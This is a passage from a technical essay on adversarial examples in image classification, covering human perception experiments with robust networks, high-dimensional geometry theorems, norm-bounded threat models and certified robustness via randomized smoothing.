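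A budget of 30 is less than a quarter of the median distance between natural images of this size, which is about 132 according to the supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. The supplement also explains that 30 had seemed safe because random noise of that length barely affected people, whose error rate was 13.4% with noise and 11.6% without.

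The noise test was a poor guide because random changes mostly cancel out, as they do in the linear classifier described earlier. Noise of length 30 typically has a component of only 30/√n, or about 0.08, along a direction chosen in advance. A guided change of the same length can lie entirely along a direction that makes a dog look more like a bird. Human vision isn't linear, so this comparison is rough, but it shows why a limit found with noise may not hold for every change of the same length.

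The experiment's brief viewing time might exaggerate the effect, but it seems to matter little. At a budget of 20, the effects were much the same at viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds.

The second problem, the forced choice, is more serious. Participants couldn't answer "none of these" or "I can't tell", so a badly damaged picture of a dog counted as a changed label even if it looked like nothing. The 60% result is better evidence of a real change in what people saw, because damage alone wouldn't lead them to the intended animal. But a faint hint of that animal may be enough to make people choose it when they have to pick one. When Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo started from random static, participants chose the intended animal 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing.

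### Robust networks as guides to human vision

Later experiments support the claim that robust networks can find directions that matter to people. Talbot and colleagues used one to make photographs of animals easier to recognise, by changing them in ways that raised the network's score for the correct animal. In a 16-way test with 62 participants and a viewing time of 17 milliseconds, accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% after a guided change of length 20. Standard editing tools made larger changes on average but did not significantly improve accuracy. The very short viewing time leaves more room for improvement than ordinary viewing would.

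Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. They used a network to design changes to photographs that would raise activity at chosen sites and leave nearby ones alone. At one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered versions averaged 514. Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible.

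Their model also predicted that adding the same change to every photograph would have no net effect on the intended neural activity. The effective direction depends on the photograph, so a single list of effective directions for all images wouldn't be enough to correct L2 distance. However, a strong neural response at a few sites doesn't show that the animal saw a different object.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports a similar contrast between robust and standard models. Small image changes derived from robust models had a recognisable meaning related to the known function of the brain region in question, while those derived from standard models did not. The images were candidates for later human experiments, so this is evidence about the models more than about people.

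Robust networks still don't categorize images the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which received conflicting labels from two robust classifiers. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers in the study agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

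The classifiers' near-chance scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem. The two classifiers disagree on every picture, so each human answer must match exactly one of them, and the average over all four has to be 50%. Reznik and colleagues' test of 17 other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, is more informative. These classifiers agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

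Researchers can therefore use a robust network to find a harmful change, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo treat their success rates as lower bounds because a better model of human vision might produce more effective changes within the same distance limit.

### How these changes compare with the usual budgets

The table compares the experiments with the usual budgets by RMS change, although the tasks and images differ.

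| Change | L2 distance | RMS change, in grey levels | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ImageNet budget | 3 | 2.0 | – |
| Usual CIFAR-10 budget | 0.5 | 2.3 | – |
| Adversarial attack on the macaw | 4.1 | 2.0 | Median participant just notices |
| Lower contrast in the macaw | 17.3 | 8.5 | Median participant just notices |
| Guided change towards a chosen animal | 9 | 5.9 | 10% choose that animal |
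| Guided change towards a chosen animal | 30 | 19.7 | 60% choose that animal |
| Random noise, 224×224 photographs | 30 | 19.7 | Errors rise from 11.6% to 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 attack made to mislead people | 6 | 27.6 | Accuracy of 57%, against 93% on unaltered images |

An attack can be visible at about the size of the usual L2 budgets, at least to someone who can compare it with the original. Changing the label people choose takes more. Even with the most effective guide, the share of people choosing the intended animal reached 10% only at three times the usual ImageNet budget. The human studies that found large changes in labels used budgets well above the usual ones, so they don't show that those budgets are unsound for photographs. (Datasets with very similar classes, such as the traffic signs described earlier, are another matter.)

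However, people are still somewhat sensitive to smaller changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, a range that includes the usual ones. In three experiments with almost 400 participants each, people looked at two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat.

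In one of these experiments, both copies contained the same adversarial change, but one copy had the change mirrored left to right. Mirroring preserves every Lp norm of the change but breaks its alignment with the picture. Participants still tended to pick the copy with the aligned change. Across the three experiments, the bias towards the copy that networks favoured was about 4 to 6 percentage points, and it grew with the budget. The photograph often didn't show a cat, so this was a slight preference between two nearly identical pictures, not a change in what people thought they saw.

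## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

An undefended CIFAR-10 network can mislabel an image after an L2 change of about 0.2, which is far too small to alter what people see. Most of the evidence suggests that these errors come from the classifiers rather than from high-dimensional geometry. The geometric explanation is that in thousands of dimensions, almost every image might lie close to any classifier's decision boundary. Several theorems prove this for particular distributions, such as random static, but photographs are distributed very differently.

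### Concentration of measure

The concentration function of a distribution of images, α(b), is the largest share of the distribution that can lie more than a distance b from a set containing at least half of the distribution. If α(b) is close to zero even for small b, the distribution has concentration of measure.

For random static, where every pixel value is uniform and independent, α(b) is at most e^(−πb²) in any number of dimensions. At b = 1, at most 4.3% of images remain outside. A distance of 1 is short, since two CIFAR-sized images of static are typically 22.6 apart.

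A flat boundary shows why this happens. Divide images of static by whether their average brightness is above or below 0.5. The shortest way across the boundary is to change every value by the same amount, so the distance from an image with n values to the boundary is √n times the gap between its average brightness and 0.5. The average of n independent values has a standard deviation of 0.29/√n, so the typical distance is about 0.29 for every n. A typical CIFAR-sized image of static is 16 from the centre of the cube but only a few tenths from this boundary. Isoperimetric inequalities extend the result to boundaries of any shape by setting a minimum on how much a set's volume grows when it is expanded to include all points within a given distance.

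### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem whose geometry is fully known. Each point lies on one of two spheres in n dimensions with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier must predict which. The paper proves that if a classifier mislabels a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where a share p of a normal distribution lies more than z standard deviations above its mean.

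A classifier keeps its errors as far away as possible by gathering them all in a cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, so a cap that covers 1% of the sphere must reach almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10 to the nearest error, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart. Doubling the distance to the nearest error would require reducing the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

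Trained networks came close to this limit. One made no errors on 20 million random points in 500 dimensions, but an attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, and a perfect classifier exists for this problem because it only has to measure a point's distance from the centre. A simple network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid learned a perfect rule from unlimited training data, so adversarial examples were avoidable here with enough data. With a million training points, 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, although the network's estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The mistakes on different axes average out for a random point, but an attacker can cause an error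 by moving the point along a single bad axis.

### Any distribution with concentration of measure

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every distribution that has concentration of measure. They proved that if a classifier mislabels a share of images larger than α(b), more than half of all images lie within distance b of one it mislabels.

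The proof is by contradiction. If at most half of the images were within b of an error, the rest would make up at least half of the distribution. Enlarging that group by b would leave out at most α(b), which is less than p, so the enlarged group would have to contain an error. Some image in the original group would then be within b of an error, which contradicts how the group was defined. So the images within b of an error make up more than half of the distribution, and enlarging this set by a further b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂).

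For images of random static and an error rate of 1%, each step covers a distance of about 1.21. So 99% of these images lie within about 2.4 of an error, whatever the classifier. Spread evenly over all pixel values, that distance changes each value by 11 grey levels in a CIFAR-sized image and 1.6 in a 224×224 one. The L2 distance stays the same as images get larger, but the change per value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of values.

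The result also covers L0 when the input values are independent, even if they aren't uniform. If a classifier mislabels 1% of inputs with 784 independent values, changing at most 85 values in each can turn 99% of inputs into errors.

### Perfect classifiers on the cube

In both theorems above, an adversarial example is an altered image whose assigned label is wrong for the altered image itself, so a perfect classifier has none. Shafahi and colleagues instead count any altered image that the classifier labels differently from the original's true class, so their theorem also covers perfect classifiers.

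They consider images in the unit cube and a classifier that gives some class at most half of the cube's volume. Draw a random image from that class. With probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

the classifier either mislabels the image or gives a different label to another image within an L2 distance of ε. U is the class's peak density, meaning how densely its images are packed at the densest point, relative to an even spread over the cube. (The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, but the proof gives −πε².)

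If U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 1 − 0.043/6.28, or 99.3%, in any number of dimensions. But U can equal 1 only if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, and nobody could tell two such classes apart. If ten classes divide the cube equally, U is 10 for each, and the probability is still at least 93%.

When classes fill the cube like this, a nearby image that the classifier labels differently may really belong to another class. If the classifier is perfect, it always does. In that case, the theorem implies that the classes are so close together that small changes alter the true label, so the norm-bounded threat model doesn't make sense. CIFAR-10 classes are farther apart than this, since the closest training images with different labels are 2.83 apart.

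The theorem is also much weaker for L∞. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1. A better proof couldn't fully fix this, because some classifiers resist L∞ attacks on most images of static. If a classifier only checks whether one pixel value exceeds 0.5, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can change the label of only about 6% of these images.

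### Photographs occupy very little of the cube

The bound is of little use for photographs because U is enormous. If a class occupies only a share v of the cube's volume, its peak density is at least 1/v, and v can be tiny even for a varied class. For example, all the CIFAR-sized images with no value above 0.5 together fill only 2^(−3,072) of the cube, so a class confined to them has a U of at least 2^3,072. The bound then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. That is more than the typical distance between two CIFAR-10 photographs, and close to the 27.7 that lets an attacker turn any image grey.

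Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volumes of real image classes. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), and pictures made by ten image generators (ResynthDB), where the task is to identify the generator. For each class, they measured the smallest box with sides along the principal directions that contained all the images. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means the box takes up a smaller share of the cube.

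| Images | Average λ at 32×32 | Average λ at 96×96 |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 |

With a volume of e^(−λn), the bound becomes informative only when ε reaches about √(λn/π). For VegSeed at 32×32, that is about 28, just over half the diagonal of the cube. At 96×96, it is about 160, nearly the full diagonal of 166. Real attacks are hundreds of times smaller, so the theorem is irrelevant to them.

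The exact volumes are unreliable. Fitting a box in n dimensions takes more than n images, and VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made up to 100 altered copies of each original by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. But an average λ of 0.80 at 32×32 corresponds to a volume of about e^(−2,460), so the estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the bound to be useful.

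### When a robust classifier can exist

A vacuous bound doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what would have to be true for one to exist. They note that human vision is fairly robust to small L2 changes, so theorems that rule out robustness must omit some property of natural images.

Their first theorem shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its images in a small volume. Suppose the images are scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1, and a classifier is correct and robust to L2 changes of ε on all but a fraction δ of them. Then at least one class must have all but a fraction δ of its images inside a volume of at most C·e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class.

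Robustly labelled images must be at least ε from the edge of their class's region, and most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its edge. For CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.5 is about 1.8% of the radius of the ball around the cube. Reducing a ball's radius by 1.8% in 3,072 dimensions removes all but about 5 × 10^(−25) of its volume, and no other shape keeps a larger share when its edge moves in by the same distance. This restriction is less severe than it sounds, because the volume estimates for VegSeed are smaller still by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

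Small volumes aren't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. The second theorem therefore also requires the classes to be mostly separated. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under any L2 change of up to ε. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about class separation, but Pal and colleagues allow some exceptions.

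They also constructed a case where the sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing. One class lies in a small cap on a high-dimensional sphere, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The bound depends on peak density, which is infinite for the first class at the centre of the cap. A flat boundary separates the two classes robustly. Neither theorem shows how to learn such a classifier from data, which may be much harder.

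### Measuring concentration directly

Volume and peak density are indirect evidence. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (*Empirically Measuring Concentration*, 2019) tested whether real images have the property the theorems need. They searched the training images for a set that contained at least 5% of CIFAR-10 and gained as few images as possible when enlarged. For L2 distance, they built these sets from balls centred on training images, then checked the result on test images.

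The best set contained 5.14% of the test images, and enlarging it by an L2 distance of 0.49 raised its share to only 5.83%. Enlarging a similar set by 0.98 raised its share from 5.12% to 6.56%. For random static, the isoperimetric inequality implies that any set with 5.14% of the images would grow to at least 34% at a distance of 0.49. Concentration in CIFAR-10 is evidently far too weak to make errors near most images unavoidable.

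The main reason is probably that photographs vary so much along a few directions. In static, the standard deviation along every direction is 0.29. A participation ratio of about 10 implies that the leading direction in a CIFAR-10 class has a standard deviation of at least about 4. A boundary perpendicular to that direction can be far from most images on both sides. Gilmer and colleagues had used the same idea on MNIST, placing a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction with the most variance so that 1% of digits fell beyond it. The average distance from a digit to this error region was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%.

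Trained classifiers mostly do worse than these sets suggest is possible.

| Images and budget | Set found by search: before and after enlarging | Trained classifier: error before and under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.1% → 2.1% | 1.0% → 20% |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 1.4% → 8.3% | 1.2% → 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 14% → 29% | 13% → 53% |

The MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks is fairly close to the best set, so concentration might explain much of its remaining weakness, but concentration can't explain the results in the other two rows.

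These sets are hypothetical error regions, and nobody has trained a classifier whose errors fall exactly there. The search also covers only simple shapes, so other sets might grow even less, which would strengthen the case against unavoidable errors. Sampling is a more serious limitation, because a few thousand test images can't show what happens in parts of the distribution they miss.

### Do larger images make attacks easier?

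Even if the theorems don't apply, higher dimension might make classifiers easier to attack in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking the images in their three datasets to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400. At each resolution they trained four kinds of network. They trained each kind without a defence and with each of three defences, which were adversarial training, JPEG compression and noise removal. This gave 192 networks.

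For each network, they recorded the mean squared error (MSE) within which an attack could make the network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This MSE fell as the resolution rose, with a few exceptions. Between 64×64 and 400×400, the MSE for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor ranging from about 6 on Food-30 to more than 20 on ResynthDB. They concluded that high input dimension is a fundamental factor in adversarial vulnerability, but left open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the effect.

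The trend looks different in L2 distance. A 400×400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one, so the MSE can fall considerably while the L2 distance grows.

| Network and images | MSE, 64×64 → 400×400 | RMS change, in grey levels | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MLP, undefended, VegSeed | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ → 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.34 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ → 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
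| ResNet-50, undefended, ResynthDB | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ → 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.67 → 0.06 | 0.29 → 0.16 |

CLIP+MLP is a small classifier trained on features from CLIP. As the resolution of the VegSeed images increased, the MSE of attacks on it fell 10-fold while their L2 distance roughly doubled, so the network could appear more robust by L2 but less robust by MSE. Distances between the photographs grew about sixfold over the same change in resolution. Relative to those distances, the attack distance fell to about a third of its earlier value.

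MSE is the fairer comparison here, because the pictures show the same things at every resolution. But Shafahi and colleagues had proved that enlarging images doesn't make robustness harder in principle, so high dimension is not necessarily to blame. Suppose L2 changes of size ε are enough to fool every possible MNIST classifier on some share of digits. If each pixel is enlarged to a b×b block, changes of size bε are enough to fool every possible classifier on the same share of enlarged digits, and the reverse is also true. A classifier for enlarged digits can average each block back to one pixel, which shrinks any change by at least a factor of b.

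The same argument applies approximately to the photographs. A network could average a 400×400 photograph down to 64×64 and then classify the smaller version. An attacker who needs a change of 0.15 on the small image would need at least about 0.9 on the large one. CLIP+MLP was fooled by a change of 0.29, so it was less robust than it could have been. The networks may be relying on fine detail that averaging would remove. This would also help explain why the undefended ResNet-50 became easier to fool, measured in both units, on ResynthDB, where the clues to an image's generator are probably faint.

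Shafahi and colleagues' experiments support this. With ordinary training, networks for enlarged digits were much easier to fool. With adversarial training, the L2 distance needed for an attack doubled each time the width of the digits doubled, as the theorem predicts. They also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56, which have almost the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, so the number of values can't explain the difference. They suggest the reason is that CIFAR-10 classes are more varied and have a lower peak density. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

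CLIP resizes every input to 224×224, so its image encoder receives 150,528 values whether the original is 64×64 or 400×400. The original's size does affect how much of that input an attacker controls. A 64×64 original has only 12,288 values to alter, and enlarging it smooths the alterations, while a 400×400 original allows much finer patterns. The lower MSE for CLIP at 400×400 may reflect that freedom rather than a weakness of larger input spaces.

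These attacks are also smaller than ordinary image files can easily store. An 8-bit file can store an RMS change of 0.11 grey levels only if about 1% of the values change by one level and the rest stay the same.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also asked how much farther an attacker must go to produce a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. For classes that fill a fixed share of the cube, they proved that the extra L2 distance doesn't grow with dimension. With ten equal classes, it is about 0.86. Their proof uses peak density, so it has the same problem with photographs as the earlier bound. In their experiments, attacks aimed at a chosen label had an average MSE about two to four times that of attacks aimed at any wrong label, or about 1.5 to 2 times the L2 distance.

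### Tilted boundaries

If a robust boundary is possible for these images, the trained classifier must be putting its boundary in the wrong place. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed that decision boundaries tilt towards the data. In Salvatore and colleagues' summary, the boundary lies close to images along directions in which the images vary little.

A two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Suppose one class is centred at (5, 0) and the other at (−5, 0), and the second coordinate is always almost zero. A vertical boundary through the origin is 5 from each centre. The tilted boundary x + 20y = 0 labels the same points correctly, but it is only about 0.25 from each centre. An attacker can cross it with a small change, mostly to the second coordinate, which carries no information about the class. The tilt wouldn't lower test accuracy, because the second coordinate is also almost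 zero in ordinary test points.

MNIST images vary little in many directions. Gilmer and colleagues placed a flat boundary perpendicular to one of these directions. It misclassified only about one digit in 10,000, but the average digit was just 0.084 away from it. A boundary perpendicular to the direction with the most variance misclassified a hundred times as many digits, yet was almost 80 times as far away on average. Neither boundary comes from a trained network, but together they show that a very low error rate doesn't guarantee that the average image is far from an error.

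### Random changes rarely find the boundary

Random noise often leaves a classifier's answers unchanged even when a much smaller, deliberately chosen change would fool it. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that if an image is close to a flat decision boundary, the probability that a random change of a given length crosses the boundary falls exponentially with dimension.

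As with the noise in the human experiments, only a small part of a random change lies along the direction toward the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random change ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one moves the image, on average, only about 18% of the way to a flat boundary. Crossing the boundary would take a deviation 5.5 times the standard deviation, which happens in about one in 65 million random changes.

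Sutton and colleagues tested this by training a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. The median network classified 95.8% of test images correctly, and an attack could fool it on 90% of images. For each vulnerable image, they tried 2,000 random changes. When these were up to twice as long as the adversarial change, at least one fooled the network for only 0.17% of images. That share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times.

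Random changes cause errors much less easily than an attack does, but if the boundary were flat, even 2,000 tries per image would produce errors for only about 0.003% of images, not 41%. The real boundary must therefore curve or come close to the image in many directions, as Paiton and colleagues also found. Strong noise may also damage some pictures enough to cause ordinary errors.

On ImageNet, an attack could fool a ResNet-50 on 94% of images. Random changes ten times as large fooled it on only 2.5% of those images. High dimension therefore makes adversarial examples hard to find by chance. This explains why a network can withstand random noise but not an attack, but it doesn't explain why the decision boundary is so close to the images. In Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adding noise during training reduced accuracy considerably and didn't move the boundary far enough to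 give much protection against attacks.

### Oversized class regions

Salvatore and colleagues explain what is wrong with the classifiers differently. They studied the full set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Many of these images look like nothing recognizable to people. The researchers sampled the set by starting with images of random static and using the network's gradients to adjust them until its confidence passed 90%.

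For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region had a participation ratio of about 3,000 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The gap was even larger at 224×224 pixels, where an ordinary ImageNet network had regions with ratios above 130,000, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP's regions had ratios above 135,000, and the region for a meaningless string of letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

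To connect the size of these regions to adversarial examples, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid, randomly placed in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the image has to cover the whole difference. In the other d directions, it only has to reach the edge of the ellipsoid.

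At D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is about 22.6 from a random image, about as far as another random image is. In simulations, the distance fell from about 22 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 7 for full-dimensional ones (squared distances of about 500 and 50).

This model explains why a larger region is closer to everything, but not why adversarial examples are so close. Even a distance of 7 is 14 times the usual L2 budget. At d = 3,000, the first term alone gives a distance of 3.5. To reduce the distance to 0.22, the ellipsoid would have to be less than one dimension short of the full space. Real class regions must therefore also be wide or oddly shaped, in ways the number of dimensions doesn't capture.

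Salvatore and colleagues tested their explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of L∞ robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have class regions with fewer effective dimensions that were farther from random static. The most robust networks had participation ratios of around 250, still far above the 10 of natural images. Distances to the class regions were slightly shorter from natural images than from static but followed the same pattern. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

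The sampling method creates some of this relationship. If a network reaches 90% confidence after only a tiny change to an image of static, the sampled image is still almost pure static, and images of static have a participation ratio close to 3,072. A short distance therefore produces a high ratio, so the two measurements aren't independent evidence that dimension causes vulnerability.

The ratio also doesn't track robustness closely in every network. One network with 43% robust accuracy had class regions with ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, so some were as spread out as those of an undefended network. Images sampled from its regions were unrecognisable. Only the classes with the lowest ratios in the most robust networks produced recognisable images, such as a horse, a dog and a deer.

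The comparison does support the broader claim that the classifiers are at fault. All 18 networks labeled the same photographs in the same 3,072-dimensional space, but their robust accuracy ranged from 0% to at least 71%, so the geometry of the photographs can't account for the difference.

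## What does robustness inside a Euclidean ball guarantee?

A classifier is robust inside a Euclidean ball if it gives the same label to an image and to every other image within a fixed L2 distance of it. Whether this is desirable depends on the distance. An L2 change of 0.2 doesn't turn a CIFAR-10 cat into a dog, so a network that changes its label has made a mistake, even if L2 is a poor measure of similarity over longer distances. A large enough ball contains images that show something else, so a network that gives every image in it the same label mislabels some of them.

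### The case for a small ball

Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-bounded threat model is highly limited and doesn't match real threats. They defend it because a classifier that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. An attacker with more freedom can always choose the small change. Robustness to small changes is therefore necessary for robustness to realistic attackers, but not sufficient.

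The test is also precisely defined. For a given network and budget, an attacker can get a definite share of images misclassified, and the shortest change that causes an error has a definite average length. Both numbers are usually too hard to compute exactly, so researchers estimate them with the strongest attacks they have, but teams that use the same budget are still estimating the same quantities.

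Searching for the worst case also reveals failures that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Another advantage of a small ball is that researchers can test a classifier on images that nobody has labelled. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that every image in the ball can take the label of the image at its centre. This works as long as the true label is the same throughout the ball.

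### What real attackers do

Most of Gilmer and colleagues' paper criticises norm-bounded defences as security research. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers must make changes that nobody can see, but found no compelling example; real attackers face other limits.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
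| A message or a harmful function | Image spam, malware |
| The look of an ordinary input | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| The content of one particular image or video | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Everything a person could notice | No compelling example |

Viewers of a pirated match will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border, so the pirate can make changes far outside any small L2 ball. A spammer doesn't start from somebody else's image.

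Papers on adversarial examples often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is easier, always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences can make this attack easier. On RobustBench, an undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 5.2% of unaltered test images, while Mądry and colleagues' defended network misclassifies 12.9%. An attacker would need about 19 tries on average against the first and 8 against the second.

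Gilmer and colleagues then attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had held up well against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digits readable. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six tries.

Neither attack breaks the defence under Carlini and colleagues' rules, because Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only up to 0.3. An attacker has no reason to stay within that limit, so a norm-bounded score is a poor measure of security, but it can still reveal a basic fault in a classifier. Ian Goodfellow, an author of both papers, defends research on small changes as basic science that may later help with security.

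Goodfellow and colleagues originally meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues argue that solutions haven't carried over. The best defences train directly on the kind of change used in the test, and their robustness doesn't seem to extend to other kinds.

### A guarantee for every change in the ball

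A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because a stronger attack might succeed. For L2 distance, randomised smoothing is a simple way to get a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how much robustness it guarantees in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Start with any classifier f, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image. Do this many times, have f label each noisy copy, and return the most common label. Suppose f gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then the smoothed classifier's label stays the same under every L2 change shorter than

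R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a normal distribution to lie below it. For p = 0.9, it is 1.28.

To see why this works, think of the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. All that is known about f is that it gives the label to a share p of the original cloud, so the proof has to consider the f that would do worst on the moved one. A Gaussian cloud has the same spread in every direction, and the two clouds differ only along δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, and gives another label to everything beyond it. In the moved cloud, the original label's share is

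Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the change. This is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On a 224×224 colour image, the noise has a typical length of 0.5 × 388 = 194, about 300 times the radius. The radius is so much smaller because, as in the earlier comparisons of noise with attacks, hardly any of the noise lies along the worst direction.

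Cohen and colleagues also proved that the guarantee can't be extended in any direction without knowing more about f. For every change longer than R, there is some f with the same p whose smoothed label would flip. So the changes that Gaussian smoothing guarantees won't flip the label form exactly a Euclidean ball. This is a good reason to use L2, and it doesn't depend on how people see images.

In practice, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. They tested 500 photographs and chose the best noise level for each radius.

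| Certified L2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

At the usual ImageNet budget of 3, only about one photograph in eight has a guarantee. The true robust accuracy may be higher, because the proof allows for the worst possible f and a trained network is unlikely to be that bad. Stronger noise gives larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise, so accuracy on unaltered images drops from 67% to 44%.

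Cohen and colleagues argue that the guarantee isn't weaker for large images, even though the formula for R doesn't contain the number of pixels, because large images tolerate more noise. A 56×56 image enlarged to 224×224 can take four times the σ and remain equally recognisable, because averaging each 4×4 block removes the extra noise. R then grows fourfold, as do L2 distances between images enlarged this way.

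### Other norms lose out in high dimensions

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, asked whether smoothing could protect against perturbations measured in other norms. With Gaussian noise in n dimensions, the radius it certifies for an Lp norm with p of at least 2 is the L2 radius divided by n^(1/2 − 1/p). For L∞ the divisor is √n, the largest possible ratio of a vector's L2 norm to its L∞ norm.

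A certified L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness to L∞ changes of up to 2.9 grey levels on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4 on a 224×224 photograph. The usual L∞ budgets are eight grey levels for CIFAR-10 and four for the photographs.

Choosing a different kind of noise hardly helps. Kumar and colleagues proved an upper limit for any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently for each value, and this limit shrinks with n at the same rate. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and a single other label taking the remaining 10%, no such noise can certify a change of more than about 0.7 grey levels per value on a 224×224 photograph.

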